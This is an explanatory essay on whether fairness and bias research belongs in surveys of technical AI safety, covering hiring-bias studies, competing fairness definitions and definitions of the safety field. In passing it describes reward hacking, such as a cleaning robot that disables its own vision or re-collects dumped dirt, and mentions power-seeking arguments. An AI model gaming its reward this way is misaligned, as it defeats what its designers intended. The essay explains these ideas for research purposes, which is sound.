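# Fairness, bias and AI ethics in surveys of technical AI safety

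## AI safety, AI ethics and the scope of a survey

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, including fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. The two overlap, since unfair treatment by an AI system is also a harm, and researchers disagree about how much of AI ethics belongs inside AI safety. A survey of AI safety is an overview of the field, such as a literature review, and its author has to decide which papers on AI ethics to include.

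Whether a paper on gender bias in hiring counts as AI safety research depends on how the survey author defines the field. Bias here means a systematic skew in data or outputs that disadvantages a group. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve applications, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's past jobs, schooling and skills stayed the same, while names, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases changed. Five large language models estimated a salary for every application, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten pairings of model and role, the male versions got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The study documents a harm from an AI system, so a survey author who applies the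 definition of AI safety above literally would include it, but one who thinks of AI safety as the effort to keep powerful systems under human control would probably leave it out.

The problem that Keita and colleagues studied is still open, so a survey author still has to decide where their paper belongs. Some evidence suggests that newer models no longer have the problem. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked for a yes or no to a phone screen. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Keita and colleagues measured something different. They asked for salaries and also varied the wording, so that men's applications carried words like "decisive" and women's words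 like "empathetic". When they held that wording constant on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, though in only one of four in the senior expert's. Gao and colleagues also regard a tilt towards women as no fairer than a tilt towards men.

Other papers are harder to classify. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) also addresses bias in hiring, a fairness problem, but its method comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which many safety researchers also pursue. Instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details such as a company's name and culture, and interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The method locates the directions in the model's internal activity that track race and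 gender and neutralises them while the model runs. This cut the bias to below 2.5% in every test.

### What each area studies

A typical safety problem begins when a designer specifies a goal badly. A cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects can get more reward by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again. Value alignment is safety researchers' term for the general task of getting a system to pursue what people intend and not merely what they specified. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches a person act, infers the goal that would best explain the behaviour, and works towards it. This is hard because people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want.

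A typical AI ethics problem concerns a system already in use. Courts in the United States have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labeled low-risk. Researchers in AI ethics ask how large such differences are, who is responsible for them, whether a defendant can contest the score, and whether courts should use such scores at all. Fairness research is the part of AI ethics that defines, measures and reduces unjust differences in how AI systems treat people or groups.

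### Two definitions of fairness in one hiring model

If a hiring model accepts 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two of the most common definitions. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. The model fails this test, and the employer would have to equalize the rates, at 30% or 40% for instance. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that among people who would do the job well, the model must accept the same share of men as of women.

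The acceptance figures alone are not enough to show whether the model passes the second test. Suppose 60 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and the model accepts 36 of the qualified men and 12 of the qualified women. Both true positive rates are 60%, so the model passes. If 60 of the women were qualified instead of 20, the 20 women it accepts could include at most a third of them, and the same model would fail.

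Suppose there are still 20 qualified women, but the employer now wants demographic parity too and raises the number of women accepted to 40. At least 20 of those 40 must be unqualified. If the model lowers its bar for women, it will probably accept more of the qualified ones as well, making the true positive rates unequal. The employer can keep the women's rate at 60% only by adding only unqualified women, as in the last column.

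| | Men | Women, at first | Women, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, of 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 35% |

The false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the model accepts, is now 35% for women and 10% for men. Hardt and colleagues call it equalised odds when both error rates match across groups, and this stricter condition is the one that collides with demographic parity outright. A little algebra shows why. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified, its base rate. Then

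acceptance rate = (true positive rate × p) + (false positive rate × (1 − p)).

If both error rates are the same for men and women, the gap between the two acceptance rates equals (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (p for men − p for women). With the first two columns of the table, that is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the 20-point gap in the original example. Parity requires this product to be zero, which happens only if the two base rates are equal or the model does no better than guessing, accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

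*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same result and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank. Of 6,000 experienced workers who applied for a mortgage, 2,000 repaid on time, as did 200 of 2,000 young workers. At one setting, the bank's model satisfies both definitions of fairness but is of no use to the bank, because in both groups it accepts 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

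Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets an employer choose carefully among men and carelessly among women as long as the percentages match, and that it rules out even a perfect model, which in the example would accept 60 men and 20 women. But Bargh and colleagues point out that parity requires no record of who was qualified, which is one reason it appears in many legal frameworks. Employers rarely have such a record, since they never see how the people they rejected would have worked, and any record they do have may reflect the prejudices of earlier managers. The COMPAS dispute was also between definitions of fairness. The tool's designers had aimed for a third property, that a high-risk label should be right equally often in each group, while its critics compared the groups' error rates. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot in general equalize both.

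Working out what different fairness criteria imply is a mathematical task, even though choosing between them is a moral judgement. A survey of "technical" AI safety therefore needs a reason beyond the word "technical" to leave out fairness research.

### How the areas grew apart, and where they publish

If differences in method do not explain the division between AI safety and AI ethics, history may. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) traces three subfields of AI that deal with social consequences, each shaped by a different danger, and finds them "siloed", with much in common but little communication between them.

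AI safety responded to the danger of human extinction. It grew out of speculation about machines that escape their designers' control, drew support from philanthropists concerned with human survival, and turned to forecasting and value alignment. Fair machine learning, which responded to inequality, began in data mining and gathered pace after the news organisation ProPublica investigated racial disparities in risk scores and lawyers argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. The third subfield, which Andrus and colleagues call human-in-the-loop autonomy, is concerned with accidents involving robots and other physical systems that work around people. It borrows from control theory and aerospace. For example, an automated car may plan a lane change around what other drivers will probably do, while keeping a separate safety check that takes over if one of them does something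 unexpected. Many outsiders would call this work "AI safety", but the researchers who do it have their own meetings and mathematics.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens human survival or would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Biased hiring is neither, but it can still be widespread. Gao and colleagues note that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, and that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

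Andrus and colleagues interpret each field's history to argue for changes in how universities train graduate students, and they do not claim their account is complete. They do not count papers or authors; later researchers measured the gap through co-authorship. They also define AI safety rather narrowly, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, dealt largely with accidents of ordinary scale.

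The publication venues are less neatly divided than three silos. AI ethics has two main conferences, both of which began in February 2018. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans. Three weeks later, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (then FAT*, now ACM FAccT) opened in New York with 17 papers and more than 450 people expected. It grew out of a workshop on fairness in machine learning.

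AIES has always covered more than ethics in the narrow sense. According to its *Program Guide* (2018), the first session of papers was on value alignment and the second, under the same chair, was on bias and fairness. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The most recent call for papers (AIES, 2026) still lists fairness and bias alongside control, alignment and scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. ACM FAccT likewise invites papers for 2027 on value alignment and on "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which study a system together with the people and institutions around it. However, it excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", which might rule out a good deal of theoretical writing about future AI, depending on the reviewer.

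Safety researchers had no independent conference in 2021, according to Andrus and colleagues. They met at workshops attached to the general conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, and at talks in the laboratories. Much of their work comes out as company reports, preprints or posts on internet forums. A survey that excludes everything from AIES and FAccT as ethics will therefore lose papers on alignment, and a search confined to refereed proceedings will miss a large part of the safety literature while finding most of what the ethics conferences publish.

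### Kinds of survey and their readers

How an author should treat the hiring paper depends partly on the kind of survey. A research agenda sets out problems that its authors think people ought to work on. They can leave out hiring bias because they consider other problems more urgent or more neglected, and they need only argue for that priority. A systematic review is stricter, because the reviewers must state in advance how they will search for and select papers, so that others can repeat the work. The rules for keeping or dropping a paper are called inclusion criteria, and two reviewers applying the same criteria should reach the same decision about the paper by Keita and colleagues. A field map sorts a body of research into topics, often with counts of papers, people or money. Its author has to find a place for the hiring paper on the map or explain why the map doesn't cover it. In all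 three kinds of survey, authors use a scope statement to explain what the survey covers, what it leaves out and why.

These choices matter because people use surveys in place of reading the field. A student who starts from an AI safety survey that omits fairness papers may take years to find the impossibility result above, even though it could help anyone trying to align a system with the wishes of several groups at once. Funders use surveys to see how large a field is. If a foundation wants to know whether research on catastrophic risk is short of money, a survey that includes fairness research will show a much larger field than one that excludes it, even though the grants are the same.

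In *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported on a workshop that brought safety and ethics researchers together, and described a "glut of funding commitments" to AI safety from companies and governments. One speaker, Shazeda Ahmed, argued that the safety community's shared outlook had made it very good at building a field and spreading its ideas. On this view, people outside the group drop out of the conversation as a result, and the report names community advocacy groups as a notable omission from much safety work. Neither Ahmed nor the report measures how much surveys contribute to this exclusion, but they probably contribute something, since a survey's reference list is one of the easier places to look for experts.

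Policymakers also consult surveys, and they already regulate hiring systems. The European Union's AI Act classes AI for recruitment as high-risk, and New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An official who drew up a list of advisers from a survey limited to catastrophic risk could easily end up with nobody who had audited a hiring tool.

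## Choosing a definition of AI safety

Researchers use at least three definitions of AI safety, and only one of them justifies limiting a survey to catastrophic risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares the three and argues for the broadest. It makes a detailed philosophical case for counting research on bias as safety research, although even the broadest definition excludes part of fairness research.

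### Three definitions in use

Under the harm-based definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Safety Conception. Many authors use similar definitions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, broadly defines safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment" resulting from what a system does. Small differences in wording can change what a survey includes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an attacker. A reviewer who used that definition would include a study of hiring bias but could exclude research on adversarial robustness, which deals with whether a model still works when someone deliberately feeds it misleading inputs.

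The catastrophic definition covers research aimed only or mainly at catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) call this "AI existential safety", by which they mean preventing risks from AI that are at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. Readers who see that name won't expect coverage of topics such as hiring. Other researchers define "AI safety" itself in much the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who describe "the AI safety problem" as the possibility that advanced systems will threaten human survival or permanently disempower people. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), who define the field as research to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". This last definition doesn't exclude other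 risks, so a reviewer who used it as an inclusion criterion would have to decide how much emphasis is enough.

Under the engineering definition, AI safety means applying safety-engineering methods to AI. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For an automated car, one hazard might be misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. Working in this tradition, Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This wording is close to that of the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

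Habli defines AI safety as a property of AI in use, not a field of research, although he wants work on AI safety to build on methods from safety-critical industries. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a stronger view, that research counts as AI safety only if it applies such methods. According to them, Weidinger and colleagues suggest this view in a 2023 paper that addresses ethical and safety risks with one approach inspired by safety engineering.

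The table below applies the three definitions to five kinds of research. In a typical philosophical argument about power-seeking, an AI system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to acquire resources, since resources help with most goals. Algorithmic recourse helps people respond to automated decisions, for instance by telling a rejected applicant which changes to the application would have led to acceptance. Some entries come from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, and the rest are inferences from the definitions.

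| Research | Harm-based | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of a hiring model | In | Out | Depends on which harms count |
| Hate-speech filtering | In | Out | Depends on which harms count |
| Adversarial robustness | In | In if the author links it to catastrophic risk | In |
| Philosophical argument about power-seeking | In | In | Out |
| Algorithmic recourse | Mostly out | Out | Mostly out |

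Only adversarial robustness can qualify under all three definitions. The engineering column is the hardest to fill in. Judged by its method, a bias audit qualifies, because auditors identify an unwanted outcome and estimate how often it occurs, much as in a hazard analysis. But safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm, and a rejected job application causes no physical injury.

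### The argument for the harm-based definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they apply, and its operative concept, which determines how they classify cases. Many safety researchers would agree that their field is about preventing harm from AI, yet they often treat research on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety similarly defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk.

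Their quotations from papers, websites and organisations show that the mismatch exists, but not how common it is. One of them has since co-written another possible example. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for philosophers, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe AI safety as a field that mitigates the harms caused by AI systems. The research directions they name are ethical AI, scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction). By ethical AI they mean instilling human values in a system, and none of the four directions is specifically about unfair treatment. They chose directions to which philosophers could contribute most, which may explain part of the omission, but philosophers have written a good deal about fairness.

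Harding and Kirk-Giannini next turn from how people use the term to how they ought to use it, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. They argue that a good definition of AI safety should explain what the field's typical research programmes have in common and help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They think a definition affects this harm only indirectly, by influencing which projects get money and which experts policymakers consult.

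A unifying explanation has to connect very different kinds of work. Philosophers who ask whether intelligent agents tend to seek power have little in common with engineers who build detectors for unusual inputs, except that both hope to prevent harm from AI. The engineering definition would exclude the philosophers' work, and the catastrophic definition would exclude much of the engineers', since research on robustness, interpretability or training with human feedback mostly uses present models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Any definition broader than the harm-based one would include projects unrelated to preventing harm, and it is hard to see what the field's projects would then have in common.

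They also argue that everyday and catastrophic harms often have the same causes. In their example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text they were trained on. This is plausible, and developers can filter both kinds of text out of the training data and screen a model's answers for both. But an example about harmful content has less bearing on a system that pursues a badly specified goal, where the fault may lie in the reward and not in the text. The 2025 study that used interpretability to reduce hiring bias is perhaps better evidence of continuity between everyday and catastrophic harms.

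Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to show that their definition would also reduce harm. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and policymakers consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, both groups consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but projects must use engineering methods and experts must be engineers. They conclude that the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm, because the other two communities automatically exclude some useful projects and people.

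They also see practical drawbacks in the Catastrophic Scenario. Technical work is easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on such a system, and only the team that claimed to have learned something about future systems would count as doing safety research. They argue that, in practice, the people who make that claim already accept the catastrophic definition, so the definition becomes a form of gatekeeping. Companies could also use this narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. If the argument is right, papers on bias and papers on catastrophic risk should appear in the same venues, and AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

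### What the harm-based definition leaves out

Even this definition includes only part of fairness research. To show that their definition is not trivially broad, Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research on AI ethics that falls outside it. Work on power and legitimacy is one example. Whether a court may use a risk score at all, however accurate the score is, is not mainly a question about harm. Accountability proposals may help prevent harm, but their main goal is justice for people an AI system has already harmed. Algorithmic recourse gives people an explanation and perhaps a way to challenge a decision, without necessarily changing the model. The definition also excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation.

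Excluding the debate over whether fairness can be measured affects fairness research more than any other exclusion. Research on preventing an outcome usually assumes that the outcome is harmful and that someone with enough information could tell whether it had occurred. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that work challenging either assumption is often not AI safety research. A study comparing the COMPAS tool's error rates for black and white defendants would count as AI safety research, but a paper arguing that no error rate captures what is unfair about the tool probably would not.

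A survey that uses Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition could include an audit but exclude a critique of the audit's fairness metric. Readers would then see the measurement without the main doubt about it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field, so the survey could include the critique on that basis. Alternatively, it could adopt a rule to include critiques of any measure it covers.

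### Objections to the argument

The two purposes do favour the conclusion to some extent. If a definition of AI safety should help to reduce the harms caused by AI systems, that already favours defining the field as research that reduces those harms. Someone who believes that the field exists to prevent human extinction would state the purpose differently, and could use the same three scenarios to show that the Catastrophic Scenario is best. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly answer that extinction is also a harm, so their purpose already gives it whatever weight it deserves, but the dispute would then be about how much weight that is. The purpose of unifying the field is less one-sided, although somebody still has to decide which research programmes are typical. A list made up of power-seeking, deception and loss of control would suit the catastrophic definition much better than their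 list does.

The comparison of communities is also less informative than it seems. Each of the imagined communities ranks projects well by its own standard, so the narrow field in the Catastrophic Scenario is not badly run. But a perfect ranking helps the broad field more, because it has more projects to choose from. Suppose a funder can afford ten projects and has twenty to choose from, ten on catastrophic risk and ten on present harms. The next table gives the total harm prevented, in arbitrary units, under two assumptions about what each project achieves.

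| | Catastrophic projects prevent 8 each, the others 5 | Catastrophic projects prevent 5 each, the others 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow field | 80 | 50 |
| Broad field, perfect ranking | 80 | 80 |
| Broad field, money split evenly | 65 | 65 |

If funders rank projects perfectly, the broad field always does at least as well as the narrow one, because the best ten of twenty projects are at least as good as any other ten of them. This follows from the set-up, so it is not evidence about AI research. A broad field that merely splits its money does worse than the narrow one in the first column and better in the second. Choosing between real communities requires knowing how much the projects achieve and how well funders rank them, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer little evidence on either.

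Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely on the same ideal when they answer the worry that catastrophic risk would lose priority in a broad field. They say it would lose only its automatic priority. If work on catastrophic risk prevents more harm than other work, it will still have priority in the Safe Scenario. If it does not, which is what they suspect, then the Catastrophic Scenario was the less safe one. This is correct for a community that ranks projects accurately. A real community may prefer results it can measure, and it is much easier to check whether a two-point gap in hiring has closed than whether extinction has become less likely. They themselves remark that work on existing systems is easier to assess, which suggests how a community could rank projects wrongly. They also attribute the risk of empty talk about safety to the narrow field, but a company in a broad field could just as well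 advertise a fall in offensive outputs and keep quiet about dangerous capabilities.

The word "aims" in the harm-based definition may cause more trouble for someone writing inclusion criteria than the problems above. It classifies a project by its purpose, and many papers don't state one. An interpretability researcher, for example, may just be curious about how a model works. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the catastrophic definition can count one paper as safety research and exclude another with similar experiments because the two are framed differently. The same can happen under their own definition when one paper mentions harm and the other doesn't.

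The argument from unity is stronger than the argument from harm reduction. It is a good reason not to present a review of research on catastrophic risk as a review of AI safety in general. But it doesn't count against publishing such a review under a narrower name, as Burden and colleagues did.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's working definition

An organisation that counts AI safety papers has to decide whether each paper qualifies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes statistics on AI research and works with analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It counts an article as AI safety research if the article focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects".

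Fairness falls under ETO's definition because of the word "intended". Where designers have not stated their intentions, ETO assumes that they did not want results that a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as illegal racial discrimination by a credit-scoring system. Undesired bias is therefore a failure of the system, and ETO lists it among the topics that normally count as AI safety, along with robustness, explainability, alignment and monitoring. Research on building a specific definition of fairness into a system also counts, but theoretical or normative work on what fairness is does not. The proof by Bargh and colleagues that two definitions of fairness usually conflict is a borderline case, since it is theoretical but implies nothing about which definition is right.

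Of the five kinds of research in the case table, this definition would include the hiring audit and adversarial robustness, and probably hate-speech filtering and algorithmic recourse, the latter as a form of explainability. It might well exclude the argument about power-seeking, because ETO considers articles whose main contribution is abstract less likely to qualify. It therefore seems to give the opposite answers to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition on recourse and power-seeking, so neither of these broad definitions contains the other.

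Some of ETO's other exclusions are surprising. It leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. It also leaves out research agendas, and taken literally, that rule excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did much to set the field's early direction. Finally, it leaves out work that uses AI to address problems that exist independently of AI, so it includes an audit of an AI recruiter but not a tool that uses AI to detect prejudice among human recruiters.

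The Georgetown analysts tested the definition by using it to label articles, and revised it over several rounds. They then wrote simple rules that used keywords and clues such as the year of publication to predict whether an article was about safety. They kept the rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. A classifier trained on the output of those rules sorted all the English-language AI articles in the database. Because both the definition and the classifier leave room for error, ETO asks readers to treat its totals as estimates.

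With this method, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The newer figures on ETO's *AI safety* page include 11,829 US articles from 2019 to 2024, which is 21% of the total and implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters in this literature, along with topics like data poisoning. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the Georgetown researchers deliberately chose a definition that went beyond existential risk. Citing the 2% as the share of AI research devoted to catastrophic risk therefore overstates that share, probably by a lot.

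### Physical, psychological and systemic harm

The harm-based and engineering definitions both refer to harm, but neither specifies which kinds count. Safety engineers have traditionally meant physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this focus. Physical damage is visible and fairly easy to measure, and hardly anyone disputes that it is bad. System safety also spread through industries like nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s, when machines mostly followed fixed rules, had few links to other systems and could do little non-physical harm.

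AI systems can do other kinds of harm, so Fearnley and colleagues would extend the list, but only to psychological harm. They would leave out systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and social structures, such as discrimination by algorithms in court decisions and racial bias in access to healthcare. They accept that such harms matter but assign them to ethical AI, which also covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms. In their scheme, safe AI is a subset of ethical AI. Filtering hate speech would then count as safety work, because abusive output distresses people, while the hiring audit would count as ethics.

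Their main reason is that, in practice, a risk assessor can hardly isolate one AI system's contribution to systemic harms, because these harms develop slowly and also depend on politics, culture and the economy. Psychological harm is easier to handle, since researchers already have tools for assessing distress and lawmakers have dealt with it on social media. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

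Fearnley and colleagues illustrate the method with a chatbot that produces abusive text. They put that event in the middle of a diagram. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, and its consequences, such as major or minor psychological harm, go on the right. Safeguards go in between, such as more adversarial testing to prevent the event and usage limits to reduce the damage afterwards.

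The practical argument is weaker for hiring bias than for something like the erosion of democracy. An auditor can measure the difference in how a model treats two groups, as Keita and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did. Estimating how that difference affects a group's prospects over decades is hard, but a bias audit doesn't need to do it. The boundary between psychological and systemic harm is also unclear. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering, with a deliberately low threshold, and they suppose that people suffered it when faulty systems led to wrongful arrests or false accusations of debt. A woman who learns that a model marked her down for her sex could claim the same harm. Hiring bias would then count as a safety problem because of her distress, even though that isn't the main thing wrong with it.

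Other authors who draw on safety engineering define the scope of safety differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes physical, environmental and "increasingly some psychological harm". Habli regards bias and discrimination as serious whether they belong to safety or to ethics, and thinks it counterproductive to consider safety apart from fairness. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds a view derived from conventional safety science in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and that view includes discrimination and bias. If a survey's author says only that it follows the engineering definition, readers therefore can't tell whether it covers hiring bias.

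*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses the engineering tradition as a baseline and traces how people have moved away from it. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. For example, bullying once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It now also includes one-off acts (vertical creep, towards milder cases) and the conduct of adults at work (horizontal creep, towards new kinds of case). In AI safety, Fearnley and Habli classify concern for users' emotional wellbeing as vertical creep, and both biased hiring algorithms and the loss of control over a superintelligent system as horizontal creep.

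From a safety engineer's point of view, fairness and existential risk are both new concerns, but other accounts of AI safety start with existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about that risk. The blog post *Alignment and safety, part one*, by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, gives a similar account. According to him, people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems like car crashes, and "existential safety" became popular later as a way to resist the dilution. In that history, self-driving cars are the addition to the original concern. Fearnley and Habli have good reasons for starting from safety engineering, because its meaning of "safety" is fairly settled,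 industrial standards use it, and many authors see AI safety as an extension of it. But the people who popularised the term "AI safety" may not have meant the same thing by it.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening of AI safety is progress. They expect it to make risk assessments more complete and to push developers to state which harms they have considered. They also link it to disputes within the field, including complaints that a broad name dilutes the field, and to a measurement problem. If safety includes every desirable property, researchers will find it harder to describe a conflict between safety and something else, such as when a hate-speech filter protects users but blocks more harmless posts from one ethnic group than from another.

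## What research surveys of AI safety say about fairness

Few people who survey AI safety argue at length for a definition of it. Most define it in a sentence or two of their scope statement, and some only imply a definition through their choice of chapters. Among the surveys discussed here, published between 2016 and 2026, the most common choice is to leave fairness out, though several that do so still cover unfair treatment under another name. Others give fairness a category or a paragraph, and a few come close to making it part of their main question.

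### An early agenda about accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers only accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates five research problems with an office-cleaning robot. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase because that is faster (negative side effects), and one rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. For example, the robot might have to ask people about every object before throwing it away (scalable oversight). Even with a good objective, learning can go wrong. The robot might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or carry habits from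 the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on fairness, along with privacy, security, economics and policy, but say they will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they list fairness with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The entry consists of one question, about how to make sure machine learning systems don't discriminate, and six references, one of them on hiring algorithms. The heading leaves it unclear whether fairness is part of safety or a separate but related problem. They explain that a thorough overview of the listed topics would be beyond the paper's scope, though many of the topics overlap with accidents.

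Fairness problems overlap with accidents more than the phrase "another class of problem" suggests. Suppose an employer wants a model that finds good workers, and trains it on the decisions of earlier managers who preferred men. The model learns to prefer men too. This fits Amodei and colleagues' description of an accident, in which the designer had one goal in mind and the system produced a harmful and unexpected result. It also fits their classification of accidents, either as a wrong objective (imitating managers instead of finding good workers) or as a failure caused by poorly curated training data.

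Amodei and colleagues propose one experiment that is close to fairness research. It would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test whether it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, for example with noisy recordings or accented speakers. Systems at the time did badly on such tests and were usually overconfident about their wrong transcriptions. A fairness researcher would want to know which speakers the system misheard and how the errors affected them. Amodei and colleagues treat the same failure as a lack of robustness, so a search of their paper for "fairness" would miss it.

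### Raji and Dobbe's critique

If an employer knows that a model marks down women and uses it anyway, the harm is not an accident in this sense, because it was expected. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object to this reliance on the designer's intentions. They found real cases that matched three of the five problems and asked what had gone wrong.

They used two fatal crashes to illustrate safe exploration. An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in May 2016. News reports concentrated on the software. Uber's did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated, put more weight on the people around the software. Both companies had the kind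 of human override that safety researchers recommend. But Uber's managers rarely reviewed their test drivers' behavior, although they could, and the agency blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Tesla's driver could have stopped the car at any time, but relied too much on Autopilot and was not ready to act.

The case on side effects is closer to fairness. Netflix ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their private records. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that legal threat. They conclude that the people who control a system can knowingly choose a goal that harms others with less influence. They also count harms from building a system at all, such as collecting millions of faces for facial recognition and paying workers poorly to label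 disturbing images. Like the harm in the Netflix case, these do not come from an AI system misunderstanding its designer.

Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson tool for cancer care, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from accessing patient records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles instead. When regulators approved a new kind of drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases would be too few to change Watson's predictions.

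Raji and Dobbe want a "socio-technical framing", in which the communities a system affects help set the safety requirements and have a real way to dissent. A survey that took this approach could hardly omit fairness, because it would have to cover who bears each harm. Dobbe (2025) later made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

The evidence is thin for so broad a conclusion. Raji and Dobbe describe their paper as an initial investigation, and they picked cases to fit three definitions, so the cases can't show how often safety failures have social causes. The Netflix case is also mainly about privacy, which Amodei and colleagues had openly set aside. The Uber case is stronger evidence against the 2016 agenda, because it is a clear example of one of the five problems, yet its official cause is outside the agenda. Amodei and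 colleagues could answer that they were listing problems for machine learning researchers, who can't reform Uber's management. That would be a fair defence of a technical agenda, but it wouldn't justify treating the agenda as a full account of what makes AI safe.

### Fairness as a future safety problem

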